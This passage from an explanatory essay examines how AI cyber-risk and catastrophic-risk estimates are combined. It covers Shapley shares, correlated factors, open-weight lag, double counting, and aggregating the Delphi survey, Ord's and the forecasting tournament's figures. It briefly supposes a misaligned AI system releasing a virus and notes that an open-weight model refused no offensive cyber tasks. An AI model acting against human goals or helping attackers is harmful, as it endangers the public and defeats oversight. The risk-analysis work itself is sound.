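Murray and colleagues use Shapley values, which average over the possible orders, but they apply them to the logarithm of the loss. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so doubling the chance of success adds the same amount, log 2, wherever it comes in the order. Each factor's share is then simply

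share = log(its multiplier) / sum of the logs of all the multipliers

The table compares these shares with attributable fractions, which measure how much of the $540 million would disappear if one factor returned to its level without AI.

| Factor | Multiplier | Shapley share | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1.5 | 24% | 33% |
| Attempts per actor | 1.5 | 24% | 33% |
| Chance of success | 2 | 41% | 50% |
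| Damage per success | 1.2 | 11% | 17% |
| Sum | | 100% | 133% |

The Shapley shares add up to 100%, but they don't measure what a safety measure would achieve. The chance of success has a 41% share, yet keeping that chance at 5% would save $270 million, which is 50% of the loss with AI and 61% of the increase.

If AI lowers a factor, that factor's share is negative. The researchers scale the shares so that their absolute values add up to 100%. If AI doubled the number of actors but halved the damage, the loss would not change, and the two shares would be 50% and −50%.

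None of the four factors was the main source of uplift in all nine models, and the number of attempts per actor was not the main source in any. The simulated experts argued that more attempts would raise the risk of being caught and would require infrastructure that attackers lack.

This division also leaves out the dependence between factors, because it starts from each factor's average. For the two experts who expected multipliers of 81 and 1, each factor has an average multiplier of 2 and receives a quarter of the credit. Multiplying the four averages gives a 16-fold increase, but the model's average increase is 41-fold. The difference comes from the factors rising together, and the division assigns it to no factor. The shares also don't identify separate causes, since none of the four factors would have risen without AI.

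### When a capability spreads

Capability diffusion, the spread of an AI capability to many users, is a common driver of this kind. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a capability spreads this year, and that if it does, it triples the number of actors, the attempts per actor and the chance of success. Each factor's average multiplier is

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6

Multiplying the three averages gives 1.6³, or 4.1. But the capability either spreads or it doesn't, and if it does, the loss is 3³, or 27, times as high. The true expected multiplier is

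0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 27 = 8.8

Multiplying the averages therefore understates the expected loss by more than half. It gives weight to impossible cases in which the capability has spread enough to attract new criminals but not enough to help them succeed.

Assuming independence can overstate the loss, rather than understate it, when the same capability also helps defenders. If it helps companies cut the chance of a successful attack to a third of its previous level, that factor's average multiplier is 0.8. The product of the averages is then 1.6 × 1.6 × 0.8, or 2.0, while the true figure is 0.7 + 0.3 × 3, or 1.6. SaferAI's models keep defences fixed, partly because attackers are likely to adopt AI faster, and Murray and colleagues list the fixed defences among the models' limitations.

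The opposite mistake is to count the capability more than once. Suppose an insurer finds that total losses triple when the capability spreads. That figure already reflects the extra actors, the extra attempts and the higher chance of success. An analyst who triples each of these three factors gets a 27-fold increase in losses instead of a threefold one. If the three factors rose equally, each should have been multiplied by the cube root of three, or about 1.44.

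If the chance of spreading is 30% and "three times" describes the total, the expected multiplier should be 1.6. This analyst gets 8.8, which is 5.5 times too high. The same calculation would be correct if "three times" described each factor. An expert could easily make this mistake after reading that AI has tripled the losses from some kind of fraud and then being asked how much it raises the number of attempts.

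The factors can also affect each other. Murray and colleagues note that a higher chance of success should attract more attackers, but that their models don't measure this effect. The effect could change how much a safety measure reduces the loss. If better defences halve the chance of success, the modelled loss halves. If half of the attackers also give up because crime pays less, the loss falls by three-quarters.

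### Who can use the capability

All nine models assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities. In practice, developers try to make their systems refuse to help with attacks. Murray and colleagues suggest a model could include access as another factor, but they left it out because people still find ways around the safeguards of even the most advanced systems.

Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer can't withdraw it or enforce safeguards on other people's computers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* covers a SaferAI test in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given. Once such a model is as capable as a restricted one, the restrictions no longer keep that capability from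 attackers.

The lag between open-weight and frontier models is a rough measure of how long safeguards can help. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts recent open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. For general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

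Suppose a new restricted model would raise the expected annual loss from $100 million to $540 million if every attacker could use it. Safeguards keep out 80% of attackers until an equally capable open-weight model appears, and after that everyone has access. If the extra loss is proportional to access, the first year's total depends heavily on how long the open-weight model takes to appear.

| Lag | Average access during the year | Expected loss |
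|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 73% | $423 million |
| 7 months | 53% | $335 million |
| 10 months | 33% | $247 million |

The calculation should count access only once. Multiplying the full $540 million by 53% would give $288 million, which is too low because the first $100 million of losses doesn't require AI. Applying the 53% separately to the increase in each of the four factors would give $272 million. This repeats the diffusion error, because an attacker who gets the model gets its help with all four.

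The table overstates the protection that safeguards give, because if someone publishes a way around them, many attackers gain access at once, long before an open-weight model catches up. It also overstates how much of the increase from $100 million to $540 million is new, because attackers can already use the previous generation of open-weight models.

### Stolen passwords in two models

One of SaferAI's scenarios covers initial access brokers, criminals who steal login details and sell them. The theft does little damage apart from the cost of cleaning up infected computers. Most of the harm comes when a buyer uses the stolen details. Murray and colleagues therefore included an estimate of the losses from ransomware attacks that begin with stolen logins.

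Adding the broker model to a ransomware model could double count losses from ransomware attacks that started with a broker. SaferAI's ransomware scenarios start with a different way into the victim's network, so strictly speaking they don't overlap with the broker scenario. But public data on ransomware often doesn't separate attacks by how they began, so an analyst who used overall figures would include those that started with a broker.

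Suppose brokers cause $20 million of clean-up costs and $80 million of ransomware losses, while all ransomware together costs $300 million. The two models add up to $400 million, but the true total is $320 million because both models count the $80 million. Now suppose that AI quadruples the ransomware losses from stolen logins and changes nothing else. The models now add up to $880 million, but the true total is $560 million. Losses therefore appear to grow 2.2-fold when they actually grow 1.75-fold. Comparing totals from before and after AI does not correct for double counting if AI has its largest effect on the losses that are counted twice.

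Murray and colleagues suggest linking the two models by making the broker model's output an input to the ransomware model. Each loss would then appear only once, at the end of the chain. The link would also have to cover other buyers, such as the attackers who buy login details in SaferAI's data-breach scenario. The broker model leaves out that use of its stolen logins, so extending it to cover every use would create a second overlap.

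### How many correlations to model

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, by Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), takes a less precise approach. Analysts start from a broad list of an AI system's features, such as its capabilities and the tools it can use, and consider how each could lead to harm and how they interact. They trace the pathways forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They then place each scenario on a ten-level scale that combines severity with likelihood, using bands that span orders of magnitude.

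Wide bands suit weak evidence. An error the size of the gap between 4.1 and 8.8 might leave a scenario in the same band, though one the size of the gap between 3 and 27 probably would not. Murray and colleagues warn that this breadth could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The likelihood formula is still a chain of conditional probabilities, from capability to misuse to harm.

Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says that most current AI risk models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified because AI capabilities tend to improve together. A system that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Four of the paper's eleven authors work at SaferAI, so they are partly criticizing their own models.

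They also warn against modeling every connection. Ten parameters have 45 pairwise correlations, each of which is another uncertain number, and the added uncertainty can defeat the purpose of including them.

A calculation shows why both points matter. Suppose that each factor's estimate is within a factor of 1.65 of the truth about two-thirds of the time, and that the logarithms of the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.5. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then assuming independence makes the expected loss too low by a factor of

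e^(number of pairs × ρ × σ²)

| Correlation ρ | Five factors (10 pairs) | Ten factors (45 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 9.5 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 29 |

These figures are somewhat exaggerated for factors that are probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Still, with ten factors, a correlation too small for most experts to notice could make the estimate three times too low. If an expert can't tell a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.3, the correction would be uncertain by a factor of more than nine. Setting the correlation to zero leaves that uncertainty out of the results without reducing it.

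Merging factors to shorten a model helps less than the table seems to suggest. If a modeller combines ten factors into five pairs, only five of the 45 connections end up inside the merged factors. The other 40 run between them, and each merged factor is more uncertain than the ones it replaced. Jackson and colleagues argue for using fewer parameters because dependence is hard to model, but a shorter model reduces the problem only if experts can judge the broader factors more accurately.

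Linking each of the ten factors to a single driver, as in a one-factor copula, can replace the 45 pairwise correlations. The benchmark scores in SaferAI's models already account for much of the dependence between factors, so the criticism applies less to them than to models that multiply ten separate guesses. SaferAI's models still omit the dependence that remains once the score is known.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions, because agreement between them would increase confidence. But agreement is weaker evidence when the models share inputs. If two models both rely on Cybench and on estimates from the same language model, they could easily agree and both be wrong.

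They also suggest checking parts of a model against uplift studies, in which volunteers attempt a task with or without help from AI. Such a study could measure dependence directly if the same people attempted several steps. Suppose half of them complete the first step and half complete the second. If the steps are independent, about 25% should complete both. If 40% do, the chance of completing the second step is 80% for those who completed the first, and 80% is the probability to use for the second step in the chain.

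## Adding up lists of catastrophic risks

Each of SaferAI's models covers one kind of attack from start to finish. Surveys of AI risk more often list many kinds of catastrophe and give each a probability, and readers will wonder how likely at least one is to happen.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm, such as the global collapse of democracy.

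If governments and companies carry on as they are, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. All 24 kept a chance of at least 5% even in a scenario with practical, affordable safety measures, so the figures without those measures should be no lower. Taking these minimum values and treating the risks as independent gives the chance of at least one catastrophe:

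1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ = 89%

Saeri and colleagues warn against drawing this conclusion. They did not ask for the joint probability, and they think catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

The threshold is also lower than the word "catastrophe" suggests. Losses of $100 billion over five years average $20 billion a year, and one expert wrote that AI-enabled scams already cost more than that. Another pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would meet the threshold, even in a future that went well overall.

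Disagreement between experts inflates the 89% too. Suppose half of a panel gives each of the 24 risks a 1% chance and the other half gives each a 20% chance. Each risk then averages 10.5%, which implies a 93% chance of at least one catastrophe. But the first half's answers imply a total of 21% and the second half's imply 99.5%, so the average of their totals is 60%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so their averages probably have this problem. Each risk also had its own panel of 34 to 163 people, who had named it as an area of expertise and may worry about it more than other experts do.

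### Limits that hold under any dependence

Even without knowing how the risks depend on each other, we can put limits on the total. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the likeliest one. It also can't be higher than the sum of the separate chances, because the sum counts every future with a catastrophe at least once:

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

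The highest figure in the survey was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and the 24 minimum values add up to 210%. The probability of at least one catastrophe therefore lies between 21.5% and 100%. It would be 21.5% if the other catastrophes happened only in futures where dangerous capabilities also caused one.

Assuming that the risks tend to rise together hardly narrows this range. By the theorem of Esary and colleagues, the probability that at least one of a set of associated events occurs is no higher than it would be if the events were independent, but here that upper limit is at least 89%.

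The 210% is more useful as an expected number. Someone who accepts all the survey's averages should expect at least 2.1 of the 24 risks to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The expected number is related to the chance of at least one by

P(at least one) = expected number / average number when there is at least one

If the chance of at least one catastrophe is 50%, futures with any catastrophe must contain at least 4.2 on average. If the chance is 21.5%, that average must be nearly ten. Experts may find it easier to judge how many entries on the list a typical disaster would involve than to estimate 276 pairwise correlations.

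### Drivers listed beside the harms they cause

One disaster could easily involve several entries, because the survey's list includes both harms and their causes.

| Entry | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | AI systems able to cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or failure |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | People using AI to make weapons or attack others |
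| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | A race that makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems |
| Governance failure | About 14% | Rules and oversight that don't keep pace with AI |

Suppose weak regulation lets companies race each other, one of them releases a model that can design viruses, and terrorists use it to start a pandemic. This one catastrophe fits all four entries. If the four entries always described the same disasters, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%. Treating them as independent gives about 56%, and adding their probabilities gives 73%.

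Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Some of the experts also thought of the entries as causes of one another. One traced severe scenarios, including catastrophes from cutting corners on safety, to competitive dynamics. Another gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe, reasoning that it directly causes racing and unsafe deployment.

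The categories come from an earlier review that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. The survey's supplementary material describes them as designed to be mutually exclusive, but according to a footnote in the main text, the reviewers placed each risk in its most relevant category without treating the categories as exclusive. This method works better for classifying risks than for estimating their probabilities, because an expert asked about weapons can't know which bioweapon scenarios to leave for another category.

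The 16.6% for competitive dynamics may be a reasonable estimate of the chance of a catastrophe to which racing contributes. If so, it cannot be added to the figures for other risks, just as smoking's share of lung cancer deaths among asbestos workers was correct on its own but could not be added to the share for asbestos.

The same overlap affects estimates of what safety measures would achieve. In the scenario with practical measures, the chance of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, 10 for competitive dynamics and 8 for misalignment, in which AI systems act against human goals. These reductions add up to 37 points, but if all four entries covered the same disasters, the overall chance of catastrophe would fall by only about 10.

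### Ord's table of existential risks

The philosopher Toby Ord published a shorter list in *The Precipice* (2020), where he estimates the chance that each risk will cause an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a permanent dystopia.

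| Risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Natural disasters, such as supervolcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |

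The total is 10% if the risks overlap completely, 17.8% if they are independent, and 19.0% if no two can happen together. Ord's own estimate of the total is one in six, or 16.7%.

Ord's estimates are too rough for us to read the gap between 17.8% and 16.7% as his allowance for correlation. Lowering the AI estimate from 10% to 9% would reduce the independent total to 16.9%. Ord writes that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, and the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* calls even that margin surprisingly precise for such a subject.

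Dependence matters less here than in the Delphi survey because the list has few entries and one is much larger than the others. It would matter more if the risks were higher. If every risk were three times its estimate, the total would be 30% with complete overlap, 47% with independence and 57% by simple addition.

Ord's one in six also assumes that humanity will take existential risks seriously and act to reduce them. He thinks the risk is about twice as high if humanity carries on as it is. This makes his total hard to compare with the survey's figures, which also use a much lower threshold for catastrophe.

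### What removing one risk is worth

Ord points out that dependence also changes how much we gain by removing a risk, using an example of two risks, one of 10% and one of 20%.

| How the risks are related | Total risk | Gain from removing the 10% risk | Gain from removing the 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 30% | 10 points | 20 points |
| They are independent | 28% | 8 points | 18 points |
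| They overlap completely | 20% | 0 points | 10 points |

Removing a risk helps only in futures where nothing else would have caused the catastrophe anyway:

gain = P(this risk happens and none of the others does)

If the two risks are independent, removing the larger one reduces the total risk 2.25 times as much as removing the smaller one, although the larger one is only twice as likely. If they overlap completely, removing the smaller one doesn't reduce the total at all, because the larger one still happens in every future where the smaller one would have.

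Removing one of two independent risks also makes it more valuable to remove the other. Once the 20% risk is gone, removing the 10% risk lowers the total risk by 10 percentage points instead of 8. A government that compares projects one at a time, assuming all the other risks stay in place, would therefore undervalue doing both.

When a list of independent risks is long, removing one of them can barely change the total probability of catastrophe. The survey's published figures for its five most severe risks, combined with the minimum values for the rest, imply at most a 9% chance of avoiding all the catastrophes that don't come from dangerous capabilities. Eliminating the risk from dangerous capabilities would therefore lower the total by at most 0.215 × 9%, or about 2 percentage points. This would be a poor reason to ignore that risk, because a country can suffer several of the survey's catastrophes,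 and preventing one of them still saves lives. For human extinction, which can happen only once, the benefit really would be that small.

Ord expects most existential risks to be positively correlated, because they share causes and solutions. A world war could increase many of them, and a successful international institution could reduce many. He considers the correlation mildly good news, because it lowers the total risk.

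This is why he also uses the concept of a risk factor, borrowed from the Global Burden of Disease study. An existential risk factor raises the total existential risk, whether or not it could destroy humanity's potential by itself. Its contribution is

P(existential catastrophe) − P(existential catastrophe if the factor is at its minimum)

Ord guesses that removing the threat of war between great powers would eliminate something like a tenth of all existential risk over the next century. He puts the total risk at one in six, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points, more than five times his combined estimates for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. But these 1.7 points shouldn't be added to the table, because war would do its damage partly by making engineered pandemics or reckless AI development more likely, and Ord's estimates for those risks already include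 that possibility.

### A tournament whose totals exceed the sums

If people estimate the total risk separately from each individual risk, we can compare their total with the sum of the individual risks. The Forecasting Research Institute collected both kinds of estimate in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The participants included experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting world events. These are their median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100.

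| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |
| Sum of the three | 0.46% | 4.55% |
| Total, estimated separately | 1% | 6% |

Both totals are higher than the sums, and the estimates for natural causes are far too small to make up the difference. Dependence can't explain this, because the chance of at least one event is never higher than the sum of the separate chances, however the events are related.

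One possible explanation is that the participants were thinking of causes that the tournament didn't ask about. Another is that the medians for separate causes may not add up to the median for the total. Suppose three forecasters each see a 3% chance of extinction from one cause and none from the other two, but each worries about a different cause. The median for every cause is zero, while the median total is 3%. Averages do add up, since each cause averages 1% and the average total is 3%.

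The Delphi survey used averages but did not include a question about the total. Its figures are also much higher than the tournament's. Saeri and colleagues note that the tournament put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but that it defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, compared with one million in the survey. They add that their experts were not chosen for their forecasting records, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

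They found their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. Differences that large can greatly change the total for a long list. If all the minimum values in the survey were ten times too high, the total assuming independence would fall from 89% to 19%.

### Where to count an AI-designed pandemic

Ord's table has separate entries for AI and engineered pandemics, but either could include a case where an AI system designs a virus that wipes out humanity. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds it unclear whether "unaligned AI" covers only AI systems that pursue their own goals or also systems that obey a malicious person. If the 10% estimate for unaligned AI excludes deliberate misuse, and no other entry includes it, the table omits some of the risk from AI.

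Suppose that Ord's 10% for AI and 3.3% for engineered pandemics both include the same one-percentage-point risk that a misaligned AI system releases a virus. Adding the two entries gives 13.3%, and the formula for independent risks gives 13.0%, but the correct figure is 12.3%. The correction makes little difference to the total, though it could affect a budget more, because counting the shared risk only under AI would reduce the estimate for engineered pandemics by almost a third.

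The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which reported in October 2026, lists 17 threats and divides them differently. According to Business Today's *Humanity's 2100 survival warning*, they include naturally occurring pandemics and the malicious use of AI, which covers biological weapons. An AI-designed pandemic clearly belongs in the second category, but there seems to be no entry for a pandemic that people engineer without AI.

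Nuclear war is harder to place on the Commission's list. The passages quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* list AI deployment of nuclear weapons as one way a nuclear conflict could begin, and also include autonomous nuclear weapons among the malicious uses of AI. A nuclear war started by AI therefore fits both threats that the Commission thinks could cause extinction.

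The Commission measures harm in years of healthy life lost, which can be added up as long as each loss is counted only once. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME* describes every threat on the list as likely to cause the loss of more than a billion life-years over 75 years. The list includes high blood pressure and obesity as separate threats, but obesity does some of its damage by raising blood pressure. Income inequality, low educational attainment and cuts to health aid are also on the list, and they drive many of the other entries. Multiplying the 17 threats by a billion life-years would therefore not give a safe minimum for the combined loss. *Nuclear conflict, malicious AI use could threaten humanity's survival by 2100* (2026) reports the Commission's view that the threats interact and should be addressed together.

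Much of this confusion comes from classifying some disasters by where they start, such as "AI", and others by how they kill people, such as "pandemic". Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, remarks that existing overviews categorise catastrophic AI risk in fairly subjective ways, and separates the stages of each pathway. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

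On this approach, "dangerous capabilities" is the first stage of the weapons pathway rather than a separate entry in the list. Chin also limits the category of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to misuse by people. A virus that an AI system released on its own would presumably count as loss of control, another of Chin's categories. A survey could give experts the same rule before asking them for numbers.

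### Claims that AI drives many risks at once

Several recent publications treat AI as a shared driver of catastrophe. In November 2026, the journal *One Earth* published a horizon scan (a systematic search for emerging or neglected issues) of global catastrophic risks. These are roughly risks that could kill a quarter of humanity or severely disrupt systems on which everyone depends. According to a summary by one of its 30 authors (Cremades 2026), the scan ranks 15 issues, of which five centre on AI and six on climate change. The integration of AI into nuclear weapons systems ranks first. The scan's list of shared drivers includes the spread of AI into the military, security, the media and decision-making, along with fragile supply chains and institutions that cannot coordinate.

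An issue could rank highly because it is neglected, so holding five of the 15 places doesn't mean that AI accounts for a third of the total risk. Some of the issues also overlap. The sixth is a decline in our collective ability to work out what is true, and the ninth is the "collapse of the truth in the age of AI". Weak state capacity, in second place, could make almost everything else on the list worse. Experts did the scan in 2024, so the ranking is two years older than its publication date suggests.

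Cremades argues that tackling shared drivers would protect against many risks at once, whereas dealing with threats one at a time leaves those drivers to produce new ones. This is plausible, and Ord reasons the same way about risk factors. But to compare the two strategies, a government would need to know how much each risk would fall if a shared driver disappeared, and it can't learn that from a ranking.

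The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a US policy organisation, reached a similar conclusion after 18 months of work with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies. Its *AI x Global Risk Nexus Project* held workshops on AI and nuclear weapons, biological risks, cyberattacks and military use, and published a final report in May 2026. The project found that AI changes the speed, scale, complexity and interaction of existing risks and also creates new ones (FAS, *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk*, 2026).

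These effects would enter a risk model in different places. If AI gives leaders less time to check a false alarm, it raises the probability of nuclear war. If it lets one group carry out more attacks, it raises the number of attempts. If a cyberattack can disable the warning systems of a nuclear power, one pathway raises the probability of another. The article doesn't quantify these effects, so a modeller could use it to decide which links to include but not how strong to make them.

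When AI is a driver of other risks on a list, whether it should also have its own entry depends on whether the other estimates already account for it. Suppose a list gives a 2% risk from nuclear war, 2% from pandemics and 3% from AI, where the whole 3% consists of wars and pandemics that AI would cause. If the first two estimates already include AI's effects, the total risk is at most 4%, and adding the AI entry would count the same 3% twice. If they are based on records from a world without AI, leaving out the AI entry would omit about 3 of the 7 percentage points of risk.

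### Estimating the total directly

One remedy is to assign each disaster to a single category. For extinction, a rule such as "count it under whatever kills the last people" would make the separate probabilities add up exactly to the total. For smaller catastrophes, this prevents the same disaster from being counted twice, but two different disasters can still happen. The sum is then an expected number of catastrophes, so it can exceed 100%.

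Mutually exclusive categories also hide the drivers of risk. If a list counts AI-designed pandemics only under pandemics, its entry for AI shrinks even though AI is no safer. Analysts can report AI's contribution separately, as a risk factor, as long as they don't add it to the list's total, which already includes it.

A survey could also ask each expert for the chance of at least one catastrophe, alongside the separate risks, and researchers could then check each person's answers against the limits. An expert who puts one risk at 20% and the total at 15% has made a mistake, and so has one whose total exceeds the sum of a supposedly complete list. Checking individual answers would avoid the problem with medians in the forecasting tournament.

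The separate total would still be only a judgement. Ord's one in six falls between the limits of 10% and 19%, but so would the total of someone who added up the table and took a little off. A partial check is to estimate how many entries a typical disaster would involve, then divide the expected number of catastrophes by that estimate. The result should be about the same as the separate total.

If the experts can name a driver, they can instead estimate each risk with and without it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 25% chance of a reckless race to build AI. Competitive dynamics then leaves the survey's list, because it has become the driver. That leaves 17 risks with a chance of 10% and six with a chance of 5%, using the minimum values. Suppose each of the 17 has a 34% chance in a race and a 2% chance otherwise, and each of the six has a 17% chance in a race and a 1% chance otherwise.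 The overall chance of each risk is the same as before:

0.25 × 34% + 0.75 × 2% = 10%

0.25 × 17% + 0.75 × 1% = 5%

If the race is the only link between the risks, at least one catastrophe is almost certain if there is a race and has a 33% chance if there isn't. The overall chance of at least one is then 50%, whereas treating the 23 risks as independent gives 88%.

In the same calculation, eliminating one of the risks with a 10% chance lowers the total from 50% to 49%, while preventing the race lowers it to 33%. A list of overall probabilities can't show this difference, because it would look the same even if the race had no effect on any of the risks.

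The estimated benefit of preventing the race depends on how well the experts can imagine futures with and without it. They would also have to supply 47 numbers instead of 24, one for the race and two for each of the other 23 risks. If governance failure were also treated as a driver and taken off the list, they would need 91.
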